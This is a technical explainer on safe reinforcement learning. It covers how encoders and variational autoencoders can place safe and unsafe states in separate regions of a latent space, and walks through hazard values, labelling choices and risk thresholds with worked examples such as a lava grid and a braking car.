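# Latent representations that separate safe and unsafe states in reinforcement learning

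## What a safe and unsafe latent representation is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A neural network called the encoder compresses what the agent observes into a short vector of numbers, called a latent state. To separate safe states from unsafe ones, the designer trains the encoder to map dangerous and harmless situations to different regions of the space of these vectors, then uses the position of the agent's current latent state to keep the agent out of danger.

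Suppose an agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal. Some cells are lava, and entering one ends the episode. At each step, the agent receives only a picture of the grid from above. The picture is 64 by 64 pixels and shows eight cells by eight, so each cell takes up 64 of the 4,096 pixels. When the agent moves by one cell, at most 128 pixels change, all of them in the cell it left or the cell it entered. This limit is the same if the agent steps to the edge of the lava or jumps across the whole grid, so the pixel-by-pixel difference between two pictures is a poor guide to danger.

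*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses grids of this type, including one where the hazards are holes in the ice, and distinguishes unsafe states from safety-critical ones. An unsafe state is one in which the violation is happening, such as standing in lava. A safety-critical state is one in which at least one available action has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. A cell beside the lava is safety-critical, even though no violation has happened there and no pixel marks the danger. It is also a feasible state if some policy can avoid every future violation from there. A useful encoder would place images of an agent beside lava close together, wherever the agent is on the grid, and far from images in which it has room to move.

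### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

The state is the full description of the situation at one moment, here the positions of the agent, the lava and the goal. The observation is what the sensors deliver, here the picture. A policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state. An agent with only a camera has to apply its policy to the observation or to a latent state instead. After each action the environment returns a reward, such as 1 for reaching the goal. It can also return a cost, a second number that measures whatever the designer wants to limit, such as 1 for entering lava and 0 otherwise.

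The common framework for putting these together is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The problem is to find the policy π that solves

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

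Here s, a, r and c are the state, action, reward and cost at step t, and E is the average over many episodes under π. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and d is the limit on cost. A designer who wants to limit several kinds of damage can give each its own cost and limit.

The limit applies to an average. With γ = 1, the expected cost in the lava grid is the probability of dying in an episode, so d = 0.05 permits an average of one death in twenty episodes. Suppose a short route kills the agent one time in ten and a long route never does. If the short route earns more reward, the best policy within the limit chooses each route at random half the time. Altman established that the best policy in such a problem may have to be random. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that in an industrial process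 with a forbidden temperature zone, the constraint limits expected cost over many episodes but does not prohibit individual violations.

Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with an instantaneous constraint, which must hold at every step. It suits cases such as a robot arm's torque limit, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. Such hard constraints are difficult to learn, and designers often enforce them from outside the policy with a safety filter, a rule that accepts or replaces a proposed action. For the averaged version, designers commonly train the policy on r − λc instead of r, raising λ while the average cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit.

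In the grid, however, the cost signal arrives only when the agent enters the lava, too late to help in that episode. An earlier warning has to come from the observation, and information can be lost in two places between the state and the latent state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, write y = g(x) for the observation of a state x, and z = E(y) for the latent state that the encoder E produces from it. No encoder can restore what g leaves out. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, give the example of a cooking task where temperature is critical but the current observations do not reveal it, so a better sensor would be needed. If E leaves out information that is in the observation, another encoder could have kept it.

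### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an input x, here the picture, into a latent state z. The decoder turns z back into a picture x̂, and training adjusts both networks until x̂ resembles x. Training needs no labels, which is much of the appeal. However, a plain autoencoder doesn't constrain where inputs end up in the latent space, so a point between two encoded pictures may decode to nonsense.

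The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, adds such a condition. For each input the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every number in the latent state, so that an input corresponds to a small cloud and not to a point. The model then draws a sample z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and the decoder reconstructs the input from z. Writing the draw in this form leaves z a smooth function of μ and σ, and ordinary gradient descent can then train the encoder through the random step. The loss for one input, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) uses it on 64-by-64 colour images, is in essence

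L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + β · KL( N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1) )

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between input and output summed over all pixels. It is small when the latent state holds enough information to reconstruct the image. The other term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the latent distribution for this input is from the prior, a distribution the designer chooses in advance, nearly always a standard normal. Kingma and Welling's original loss uses a more general likelihood in place of the squared error and has no weight β (equivalent to β = 1), which was added later. *Variational Autoencoders for exteroceptive perception in reinforcement learning-based collision avoidance* (2024) also uses β, and describes the KL term as making the latent space well structured and continuous.

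For a single latent number, the KL divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, but an encoder that outputs those values for every picture gives the decoder no information about any of them. At μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, values precise enough to carry information, the divergence is about 3.8. The KL term therefore penalizes the encoder for passing information to the decoder, and β scales that penalty.

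### Why an ordinary VAE need not separate safe from unsafe

Neither term of the loss contains a safety label, so minimizing the loss can produce a latent state that omits a hazard. Suppose the lava is a white patch of two pixels by two on a black background, equally likely to be in any of 1,024 places. If the latent state omits the patch, the decoder fills in background and the squared error is about 4, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Recording the patch's location removes that error but adds at least ln 1,024, or about 6.9, to the KL term on average. At β = 1, the loss is therefore lower when the encoder leaves out the lava.

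At β = 0.5, encoding the patch gives a lower loss than omitting it. The same is true at β = 1 for a patch of eight by eight pixels, because omitting it would add a squared error of about 64. The outcome depends on the patch's size, its contrast and β, regardless of whether the patch is deadly.

The VAE in David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) reproduced irrelevant brick patterns on the side walls of a Doom level, but failed to reproduce task-relevant road tiles in a car racing game. They explained that unsupervised learning has no information about what will be useful for the task. They thought that training the VAE jointly with a model that predicts reward might make it focus on the relevant parts of the image, but that the VAE may then need retraining for each new task. An encoder trained with safety labels would seem to face the same trade-off, because what counts as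 a hazard changes from task to task.

More recent work on world models, learned models that predict the next latent state from the current one and an action, has often returned to this problem. In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) argue that standard benchmarks often hide it because their backgrounds are static and the important objects fill much of the frame. An experiment by Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) in *R2-Dreamer* fits that account. They shrank the important objects in five control tasks, reducing the target in a reaching task to a third of its size and the ball in a ball-and-cup task to a twelfth. Their model, which has no decoder, had performed about as well on 20 standard tasks as DreamerV3, a leading world model that learns by reconstruction. It did much better than DreamerV3 on the tasks with shrunken objects.

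These results are in the direction the arithmetic predicts, but they don't show that reconstruction is the only cause. Models that have no decoder and rely on randomly shifted training images also fell behind, and adding such shifts to Morihira and colleagues' model made it worse on these tasks. The scores also measure reward, not safety violations.

One fix is to give some pixels more weight in the reconstruction error. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) weights each pixel by how strongly an existing controller reacts when that part of the image is covered. This helps preserve the regions the controller relies on, but it would do little for an obstacle the controller has not learned to notice, which may be the kind that matters most for safety. The problem also occurs without a decoder: Mootz and colleagues found that a block visible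 in the camera image was missing from the latent state of a world model trained on prediction rather than image reconstruction.

The designer needs the representation to separate safe states from unsafe ones as well as keep the obstacle. The KL term draws every input towards the same prior, so safe and unsafe pictures share one cloud around zero, where pictures that look alike tend to be close together. For example, an agent one cell from the lava looks much like an agent two cells from it, so the two pictures tend to have similar encodings.

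### Separate distributions and decision boundaries

Researchers use the phrase "safe and unsafe regions of a latent space" in two senses. In the strict sense, training pushes the latent states of safe and unsafe situations into two separate distributions, for instance by giving each safety label its own prior. In the looser sense, all the latent states follow one distribution, and the designer draws a boundary through it afterwards.

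*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) is an example of the looser kind. It searches the latent space of a VAE for two barrier functions, each defining a safe region that contains the agent's starting states. Each function allows a specified amount of unsafe behaviour at a specified confidence level, and the stricter region lies inside the more lenient one. The aim is to expand the safe region outwards from the starting states. The VAE's loss plays no part in this, and no term in it creates a gap in the latent space where the boundary will lie.

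Separating safe and unsafe latent states into two distributions leaves a margin between them, where few states lie. Suppose a latent state is a single number, and safe and unsafe states are equally common and follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred on −2 and 2 respectively. The distributions overlap slightly, so a threshold at 0 misclassifies 2.3 per cent of each, but only about 1 per cent of all latent states lie within 0.1 of the threshold. Suppose instead that all latent states follow a single standard normal distribution, and a threshold at 1 labels everything above it unsafe. Even if this threshold makes no errors, nearly 5 per cent of latent states lie within 0.1 of it, close enough for a slight disturbance in the image to change their classification.

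A flexible classifier can follow a complicated boundary, so it may still separate safe from unsafe states well enough if the latent state has kept the relevant information. If that information is lost, no classifier will be good enough. Mootz and colleagues state formally that any filter using only the latent state and the proposed action must give the same answer for two situations that share a latent state, even if the action is safe in one and causes a collision in the other. A better encoder can fix this if the observation shows the difference between the two situations.

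Many systems fall between the two senses. Their designers train the encoder on safety labels so that a classifier can predict the label from the latent state, but they don't prescribe a distribution for either class. The labels shape the latent space without guaranteeing how far apart safe and unsafe states will be, so researchers need to measure the separation.

### From the latent space to the policy

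A separated latent space can influence what the agent does in four ways:

- **Extra input.** The policy receives the latent state, or a safety estimate computed from it, alongside its usual observation, and training determines what use it makes of it.
- **Penalty or constraint.** The latent state supplies an estimate of future cost for use in training, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, where a latent model predicts violations and a safety critic, a network that estimates the cost to come, helps to train the policy.
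- **Restriction on the actions it can generate.** Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a conditional VAE, whose decoder also receives the current state, to reproduce mainly low-cost actions, and then let the policy decode actions only from the high-probability region of the prior.
- **Override.** At run time, the safety filter in Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, lets a proposed action proceed if it is safe and otherwise hands control to a backup policy.

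These uses do not all need the same kind of separation. An override can work with just a boundary, since it makes a yes-or-no decision. Generating actions requires a distribution to sample from, but one may be enough. Koirala and colleagues, for example, use a single standard normal prior, weight the training data towards low-cost actions, and never model unsafe actions as a separate distribution.

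## Deciding which states count as unsafe

An encoder trained only on safety labels learns to separate safe from unsafe states as the labels define them, and the training doesn't reward finer distinctions. Suppose a designer labels pictures of the lava grid unsafe only when the agent is standing in lava. A picture of the agent one step from the lava then has the same label as a picture of the agent in the middle of an empty floor. A contrastive loss, which pulls latent states with the same label together and pushes the others apart, will pull the latent states of these two pictures together. For the latent space to give a warning before the agent enters the lava, the label has to change before the agent gets there.

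### Competing definitions

The simplest approach is to label a state unsafe if a violation has already happened. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) have the engineer list these states, since engineers usually know what they want to rule out, such as a car driving on the wrong side of the road.

*Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) treats a state as undesirable if the next action could cause a violation. Anisimov and colleagues call such states safety-critical. In the paper's lava grids, the agent can only turn left, turn right or move forward, so when it stands beside lava, its state is undesirable only if it faces the lava.

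A stricter test counts a state as unsafe if every possible sequence of actions from it leads to a violation. Thomas and colleagues call such states irrecoverable, and *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats them as infeasible. The feasible states form the feasible set. An engineer can rarely list the infeasible states by hand, because that requires knowing how the system moves between states.

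The last definition depends on a particular policy. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) defines a policy's feasible set as the states from which that policy stays safe with probability 1. A designer can test for this by switching to a backup policy and checking whether it recovers. *Leave no Trace* (2017) does this with a policy trained to return the agent to a set of safe states, and counts a state as irreversible after N failed attempts. A larger N wrongly labels fewer states irreversible, but leaves the agent stuck for longer when the state really is irreversible. Even after N failures, another policy might have succeeded.

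Labels of this kind also go out of date as the policy trains. In a braking simulation by Yang and colleagues, the set of states that the policy could keep safe grew from a small region after 10 training iterations to nearly the whole feasible set after 10,000.

### A braking car

A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. If there is an obstacle 8 m ahead, no violation has occurred yet, but the state is infeasible. Even if the car brakes fully and immediately, it hits the obstacle after 1.1 seconds at about 4.5 m/s. If the obstacle is 12 m ahead, the state is feasible, because the car can stop 2 m short. It must start braking within 0.2 seconds to avoid a collision.

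The definitions label these two states differently. The table assumes time steps of 0.1 seconds and a cautious backup policy that brakes at only 4 m/s², so it needs 12.5 m to stop.

| A state is unsafe if | Obstacle at 8 m | Obstacle at 12 m |
|---|---|---|
| a violation has occurred | Safe | Safe |
| a violation is possible at the next step | Safe | Safe |
| no policy can avoid a violation | Unsafe | Safe |
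| the backup policy fails to avoid one | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Looking one step ahead works in the lava grid because the agent can change course at once, but it fails for the car, whose momentum may keep it from changing course in time. It also labels some feasible states as unsafe, such as those where the agent faces lava but can still turn away.

A longer look-ahead can solve the car's problem. Thomas and colleagues assume that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps. For the car, this number is 20, because within two seconds of full braking it has either stopped or crashed. Yang and colleagues varied the look-ahead in their simulation, where the car could brake at 10 m/s². A controller that checked only a few steps ahead braked too late and crashed from some feasible states. With ten steps, it was safe from almost every feasible state.

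### The hazard value and its recursion

A yes-or-no label treats a car that can stop 2 m short of an obstacle the same as one that can stop 200 m short. The hazard value adds a margin. It starts from a signal h(s), which is positive during a violation and zero or negative otherwise. For the car, Yang and colleagues use h = −d, where d is the distance to the obstacle. The hazard value is the worst future signal under the best available policy:

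V(s) = min over π of max over t ≥ 0 of h(sₜ),  with s₀ = s

The feasible set is then the set of states with V(s) ≤ 0. For the car, the best policy is full braking, which gives V = v²/(2b) − d, where v is the speed, b the braking rate and d the distance to the obstacle. V is 2 when the obstacle is 8 m away and −2 when it is 12 m away.

From here on, a positive hazard value means that a violation is unavoidable. Some papers use the opposite sign, including *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) and *CrossSafe* (2026). In both, a negative value means that a violation is unavoidable, and the minimum and maximum swap places. Multiplying their values by −1 converts them to the convention used here.

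The definition covers the whole future, but it can be rewritten to cover one step at a time. Split the maximum into the present signal h(s) and the worst signal from the next step onwards. No policy can change h(s), so the minimum applies only to the rest. If action a leads to the state f(s, a), the best result any policy can achieve from there is V(f(s, a)). Therefore

V(s) = max{ h(s), minₐ V(f(s, a)) }

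This recursion lets a designer label only the collisions and compute which earlier states were already doomed.

As a learning rule, however, it has a flaw: it has many solutions. Any constant at least as large as the highest value of h satisfies the equation, so an estimate that starts too high everywhere can stay there. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced the discounted form that most later work uses:

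V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), minₐ V(f(s, a)) }

Here γ is between 0 and 1. Each update multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. As γ approaches 1, that solution approaches the true hazard value.

With γ below 1, the solution can have the wrong sign. Suppose h is −1 before a collision and 1 during it, and the collision is unavoidable and n steps away. Working backwards from the collision gives V = 2γⁿ − 1. If the simulator checks for collisions every 0.1 seconds, it detects one at the 12th check for the braking car that started 8 m from the obstacle, so n = 12. With γ = 0.99, V is about 0.77, which is correctly positive. With γ = 0.9, V is about −0.44, so the car is classified as safe even though it will crash.

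Designers therefore often raise γ towards 1 during training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different recursion, meant to converge without moving the boundary at zero. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) keep the discounted form in *FAITH*, but warn that discounting and approximation errors make the learned value a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate.

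Learning can also be slow, because each update passes information about a failure back by only one step. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the discounted recursion, a one-step method, with a multi-step method that takes the worst signal over a random number of future steps. They used a simulated humanoid robot with a fixed walking policy, so there was no minimum over actions to compute. On flat ground, the one-step method classified 49 per cent of the states that led to a loss of balance as safe, compared with 0.21 per cent for the multi-step method. The one-step method gave 22 per cent of the longest possible warning time, and the multi-step method gave 99.98 per cent.

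A one-step version without the discount did almost as badly, which suggests that slow propagation was the main problem. The advantage was smaller on a real robot that the researchers pushed off balance, with error rates of 45 and 20 per cent.

The hazard value gives a useful margin only if h varies among safe states, as a distance does. When an environment returns only a cost of 0 or 1, as many do, a designer can learn γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the policy's first violation. Yang and colleagues call this the constraint decay function. It is 1 during a violation and 0 if none ever occurs. For random environments, the safety critic in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) estimates a discounted probability of failure instead. Distant violations are hard to detect with either quantity. At γ = 0.9, a violation that is certain to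 occur in 50 steps has a value of 0.005, which a neural network may not distinguish from zero.

### Labels on states, actions and trajectories

A label on a state is enough to raise an alarm, but not to choose an action. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s with the obstacle 10.5 m ahead. The state is feasible because the car can stop half a metre short of the obstacle if it brakes now. But if it coasts for 0.1 seconds first, it will be 9.5 m from the obstacle and unable to stop in time.

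With state labels alone, comparing actions requires a model that predicts where each action leads. Zhang and colleagues therefore learn a hazard value Q(s, a) for each state-action pair. It is the worst future signal if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the best policy. The state's hazard value is the lowest Q over all actions.

Labeling whole trajectories takes less work, since the designer only has to mark which episodes ended in a violation. But a drive that ends in a crash may begin 200 m from the obstacle, in a situation that also occurs in many safe drives. If every frame of the crashed drive is labeled unsafe, nearly identical frames will have opposite labels, and no encoder can separate them reliably.

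A person can find the first irreversible state in a trajectory without looking at every frame. All the states after it are irreversible too, so *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a binary search. The person judges the middle frame, which rules out half of the trajectory, then repeats this on the remaining half. A trajectory of 1,000 steps takes about ten judgements. Binary search does not work for Doan and colleagues' undesirable states, because an agent can face lava, turn away and face it again.

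### Contrastive risk prediction

An episode may end without a violation only because it stopped just before one, so its states and actions were not necessarily safe. Chen and colleagues assumed that a robot that was safe at the end of an episode would remain safe, and they acknowledge that labels based on this assumption can be biased.

Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, do without safe examples. They train a classifier F to distinguish state-action pairs in trajectories that ended in a violation from pairs in all trajectories, good and bad. Let y = 1 mean that a pair leads to an unsafe state. The ideal classifier's output is

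F(s, a) = p(s, a | y = 1) p(y = 1) / [ p(s, a | y = 1) p(y = 1) + p(s, a) ]

The quantity the designer wants is the risk, p(y = 1 | s, a). By Bayes' theorem, it equals p(s, a | y = 1) p(y = 1) / p(s, a). Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for F by p(s, a) gives F = risk / (risk + 1), and therefore

risk = F / (1 − F)

Suppose a pair occurs ten times in the data, four of them in trajectories that ended badly. The classifier's training set contains it four times as a positive example and ten times as a background example. The ideal output F is 4/14, or about 0.29, which the formula converts to a risk of 0.4. A risk cannot exceed 1, so F cannot exceed 0.5, and Zhang and Guo scale the classifier's output to that range.

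The formula requires positive examples to be weighted by how often they occur in the data. Designers often handle rare classes by drawing equally from the two groups. If one pair in ten comes from a bad trajectory, this makes F/(1 − F) ten times too high.

Zhang and Guo place a pair in the unsafe region when its risk exceeds a threshold. This risk depends on the policies that collected the data. If most of those policies braked late, a car 12 m from the obstacle has a high risk even though its state is feasible. The method also does not fully solve the problem of unfinished episodes. If an episode stops just before a crash, its pairs count only as background, which lowers their estimated risk.

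### Sources of labels and the shortage of unsafe examples

In a simulator, labelling takes almost no effort because the program has access to the true state. Nakamura and colleagues labelled 2,000 trajectories of a simulated car automatically. For a real robot arm handling an open bag of sweets, they marked one frame by hand in each of 1,300 trajectories. This took about 2.5 hours, or seven seconds per trajectory.

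Labeling spills was quick because they are easy to see. It is much harder to spot the earlier moment when the arm has pulled up the bottom of the bag too fast and nothing can prevent a spill. Nakamura and colleagues used a version of the hazard recursion that works on latent states to identify that moment.

A cost signal from the environment is also easy to obtain, but it reflects only the action the agent took. Doan and colleagues store each observation with a safety label obtained at the next step. If that label depends on what happened, an agent that faces lava and turns away produces a safe label for an undesirable state. An agent choosing at random among its three actions would turn away two times out of three.

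Unsafe examples are usually scarce, whatever the source. The drone training data in *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had 76 safe stretches of flight for each unsafe one, so a predictor that always predicts "safe" would be right 98.7 per cent of the time. The imbalance is worse for a contrastive loss that compares random pairs, because 97.4 per cent of pairs would contain two safe examples, 2.6 per cent one of each, and 0.02 per cent two unsafe ones.

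When unsafe examples are scarce, common remedies are to give them more weight or to generate artificial ones. Ayotunde and colleagues instead relabel some safe stretches of drone flight as unsafe, mainly those in which the drone flew erratically. Their predictor had an F1 score of 0.80, 14 percentage points above the best competing predictor. F1 combines the share of unsafe stretches detected with the share of alarms that were correct. On a second dataset, of a four-legged robot getting stuck in a forest, the score was 0.52, a gain of 4 points.

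Some of the labels this approach adds are wrong because, as Ayotunde and colleagues point out, a drone can fly erratically while far from any obstacle or smoothly while dangerously close to one. Better predictions may justify these errors, but an encoder trained on the new labels might learn to separate erratic flight from smooth flight.

Collecting more unsafe examples means causing more violations or near misses. Chen and colleagues did this by disturbing their simulated robot at the start of each episode, which would be expensive with real hardware. The shortage of unsafe examples can also grow during training, because a better policy produces fewer violations. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep old unsafe and borderline transitions in a large memory.

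### How labelling errors appear later

**Labels that change too late** lead to correct but useless alarms. If only collisions count as unsafe, the latent state of the car 8 m from the obstacle is still in the safe region. By the time the latent state leaves that region, a backup policy can no longer prevent the collision.

**Too many unsafe labels** make the agent overly cautious. Doan and colleagues describe an earlier method that treats an action as unsafe if its estimated value is below the average for that state. Almost every state has such an action, even on open floor, so the method can keep an agent in a safe area and away from its goal. Even a single false unsafe label can block a whole region of latent states and actions if a safety filter makes one decision for each small region. Mootz and colleagues study such filters. They prove that a filter of this kind can accept no unsafe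 transition in the data only if it rejects every safe transition that shares a region with an unsafe one.

If the same image is sometimes labeled safe and sometimes unsafe, a contrastive loss pulls its latent state toward both groups. The state tends to end up between them, where a small change in the threshold changes its classification.

**Missing examples** cause errors that are harder to predict. If the data contain no accidents of a certain kind, the encoder will probably place the states that lead to such accidents near other states that look similar, which may be safe.

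Correcting the labels takes less work if they were not used to train the encoder. Nakamura and colleagues trained the safety classifier together with the world model in simulation, but added it afterwards in their experiments with the real arm. When the classifier is added afterwards, a designer can relabel the data and retrain only the classifier, if the latent state has kept the relevant information.

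Testing on held-out data may not reveal these errors, because the test labels usually follow the same rule as the training labels. An encoder trained to recognize collisions could separate every held-out collision from every other state and still identify them too late for the agent to brake. To discover this problem, the designer has to measure how often the agent crashes when it drives.

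## Training a variational autoencoder with a safe and an unsafe distribution

If the training states are labelled safe or unsafe, a VAE can use the labels in its prior. A standard VAE pulls every encoding towards the same distribution, usually N(0, 1). The two-prior version has one normal distribution for safe states and another for unsafe states, and its KL term pulls each state's encoding towards the distribution for its label. After training, comparing a new state's encoding with the two distributions gives an estimate of how likely the state is to be unsafe.

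Researchers already use such models for anomaly detection, where the labels are "normal" and "anomalous" instead of safe and unsafe. *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2019) trains a VAE with one prior for each label, and Nishida, Endo and Kawaguchi (2023), in *Zero-shot domain adaptation of anomalous samples for semi-supervised anomaly detection*, call the same design a two-class VAE. No published study of safe reinforcement learning appears to have trained a policy on this kind of VAE. *SAFER* (2022) comes close because it encodes recent states as a normally distributed "safety variable", but it learns that variable by contrasting safe and unsafe actions and has no separate prior for each label. The construction below combines standard parts, and the evidence on how it behaves comes from handwritten digits, road scenes, particle physics and molecules.

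### The loss and the risk estimate

Let c be the safety label of an observation x, and let m_c be the mean of the prior for that label. The loss for one labelled observation is

L(x, c) = ‖x − x̂‖² + β · KL( N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(m_c, 1) )

The only change from the standard VAE loss is that the prior's mean depends on the label. For a latent state of one number, the KL divergence is

KL = ½ [ (μ − m_c)² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² ]

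and for a longer latent state the terms for each number add up.

The label determines which prior the KL term uses, but the encoder receives only x. If the encoder also received the label, it could map each state to the correct region of latent space without learning to detect lava. It would then have no basis for placing states at run time, when no label is available.

To read off the risk, the designer applies Bayes' rule. If π is the share of states that are unsafe, then

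p(unsafe | z) = π p(z | unsafe) / [ π p(z | unsafe) + (1 − π) p(z | safe) ]

where p(z | unsafe) and p(z | safe) are the densities of the two priors at z.

Suppose the safe prior is N(2, 1) and the unsafe prior is N(−2, 1), where the choice of signs is arbitrary. The encoder maps a picture of the lava grid to N(1, 0.25), which has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. If the picture is labelled safe, the KL divergence is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39), or 0.82. If it is labelled unsafe, the squared distance between the means is 9 instead of 1, and the divergence is 4.82. Training pulls the encoded mean towards the mean of the labelled prior in proportion to the distance between them, so the pull in this example is three times as strong if the label is unsafe.

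With equal numbers of safe and unsafe states, the chance of being unsafe at the single point z = 1 is 1.8 per cent. Nishida and colleagues instead average the Bayes formula over the encoder's whole distribution for a picture. Here that gives about 6.8 per cent, because the part of the distribution nearest to zero is much riskier than the mean. A designer who uses only the mean will understate the risk of pictures that the encoder is unsure about.

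### What the base rate does to a threshold

With these priors the Bayes formula simplifies to

ln [ p(unsafe | z) / p(safe | z) ] = ln [ π / (1 − π) ] − 4z

With equal base rates, the odds are even at z = 0. If only 5 per cent of states are unsafe, the first term is −2.94, and the even-odds point moves to about z = −0.74. States between −0.74 and 0 are closer to the unsafe mean, but most are safe because safe states are much more common.

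The filter treats everything below its threshold as unsafe. Setting the threshold at the even-odds point gives the fewest mistakes in total, but most of those mistakes are the dangerous kind, in which an unsafe state is treated as safe. The table shows three thresholds, assuming that 5 per cent of states are unsafe and that the encodings follow the priors exactly.

| Threshold | Best if missing an unsafe state is | Unsafe states missed | Safe states flagged | All states misjudged |
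|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.74 | as bad as a false alarm | 10.3% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 0 | 19 times as bad | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.41 | 100 times as bad | 0.8% | 5.6% | 5.4% |

Lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.74 cuts the total error by almost two thirds but more than quadruples the share of unsafe states that are classified as safe. If a miss leads to a collision and a false alarm to a moment of unnecessary braking, the threshold should probably be above zero. Because the base rate of unsafe states falls as the policy improves, a threshold set for an early policy may not suit a later one.

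All of these percentages assume that the encodings follow the priors, which the loss encourages but does not guarantee. Consider a picture that is unsafe one time in ten, perhaps because the camera cannot see what is behind a wall. If half of all states are unsafe and the KL term acts alone, the best mean for this picture is the average of the two priors' means weighted by the label frequencies, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6. The Bayes formula at z = 1.6 gives a risk of 0.17 per cent, about sixty times too low. Averaging over the encoder's distribution for the picture, which would have a variance of 1 in this case, gives about 7 per cent, much closer to the true 10 per cent. However, the reconstruction term usually narrows this distribution, which moves the estimate back towards 0.17 per cent. The output is therefore best treated as a score, and the designer has to check it against held-out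 data before calling it a probability.

### Unlabelled states and the mixture prior

Labels are often available for only some of the data. For an unlabelled state, the designer can use both priors at once, as a mixture:

p(z) = (1 − π) N(z; 2, 1) + π N(z; −2, 1)

The KL divergence from a normal distribution to a mixture has no exact formula, so the program estimates it by sampling z from the encoding and computing ln q(z) − ln p(z), where q is the density of the encoding and p is the density of the mixture. The loss for labelled states is still the one given above.

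The mixture pulls each unlabelled state towards both means, in proportion to the current estimated probability of each label. This can reinforce an early mistake. Suppose 5 per cent of states are unsafe and an unlabelled state has an encoding of −0.5. The encoding is nearer to the unsafe mean, but the Bayes formula gives the state only a 28 per cent chance of being unsafe, so the KL term pulls the encoding towards 0.88. If the state is unsafe, this moves it away from the correct mean.

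Nor is there any reason for the two halves of the mixture to correspond to safe and unsafe unless labels tie them down. Dillon, Plehn and colleagues (2021), in *Better Latent Spaces for Better Autoencoders*, trained a VAE with a two-part mixture prior on 200,000 simulated images of particle jets, half from top quarks and half from ordinary background processes, without using labels. The program was free to learn the means, widths and weights of both parts. At first the two parts collapsed onto each other. The researchers then added a term that pushed them apart, based on the Ashman distance

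D = √[ 2(m₁ − m₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) ]

where a value above 2 indicates clear separation. The term levels off as D grows, so it stops pushing once the parts are well apart.

This produced two stable clusters, but they did not match the two kinds of jet. Top jets all fell in one cluster, while background jets fell in both. Dillon and colleagues inspected the clusters and found that the model had sorted the jets by how many pixels were active. The latent space was no better for classification than that of an ordinary VAE. In the lava grid, an unlabelled mixture could just as easily divide pictures by the amount of lava on the map, or by which half of the grid the agent is in.

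### Choosing the priors and the weights

The designer can fix the priors' means or let training adjust them. *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* fixes them, at an offset of between 2 and 10. *Latent space conditioning for improved classification and anomaly detection* (2019) gives each label its own normal distribution, such as one for each of the ten digits, with a variance of 1 and a mean to be determined. Learned means can settle where the data fall, which matters more with ten classes than with two. But if the means move together, the KL term can shrink without any separation between the classes. With only a safe and an unsafe class, fixing the means seems less risky.

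**Distance between the priors.** If the encodings match the priors and the two classes are equally common, 16 per cent of each class is misclassified with means at ±1, 2.3 per cent with means at ±2 and 0.13 per cent with means at ±3. But moving the means further apart makes the encoder more sensitive to noise, because the label often changes abruptly where the state changes gradually. The braking car from the previous section can stop if the obstacle is 10.1 m away but not if it is 9.9 m away, and the two camera images are almost identical. To put them near separate priors, the encoder has to turn this tiny difference into a jump of 4 in the latent state if the means are at ±2, and a jump of 20 if they are at ±10. Larger distances also make the Bayes formula more overconfident. With means at ±5, the picture that is unsafe one time in ten would get a mean of 4, where the estimated risk is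 effectively zero.

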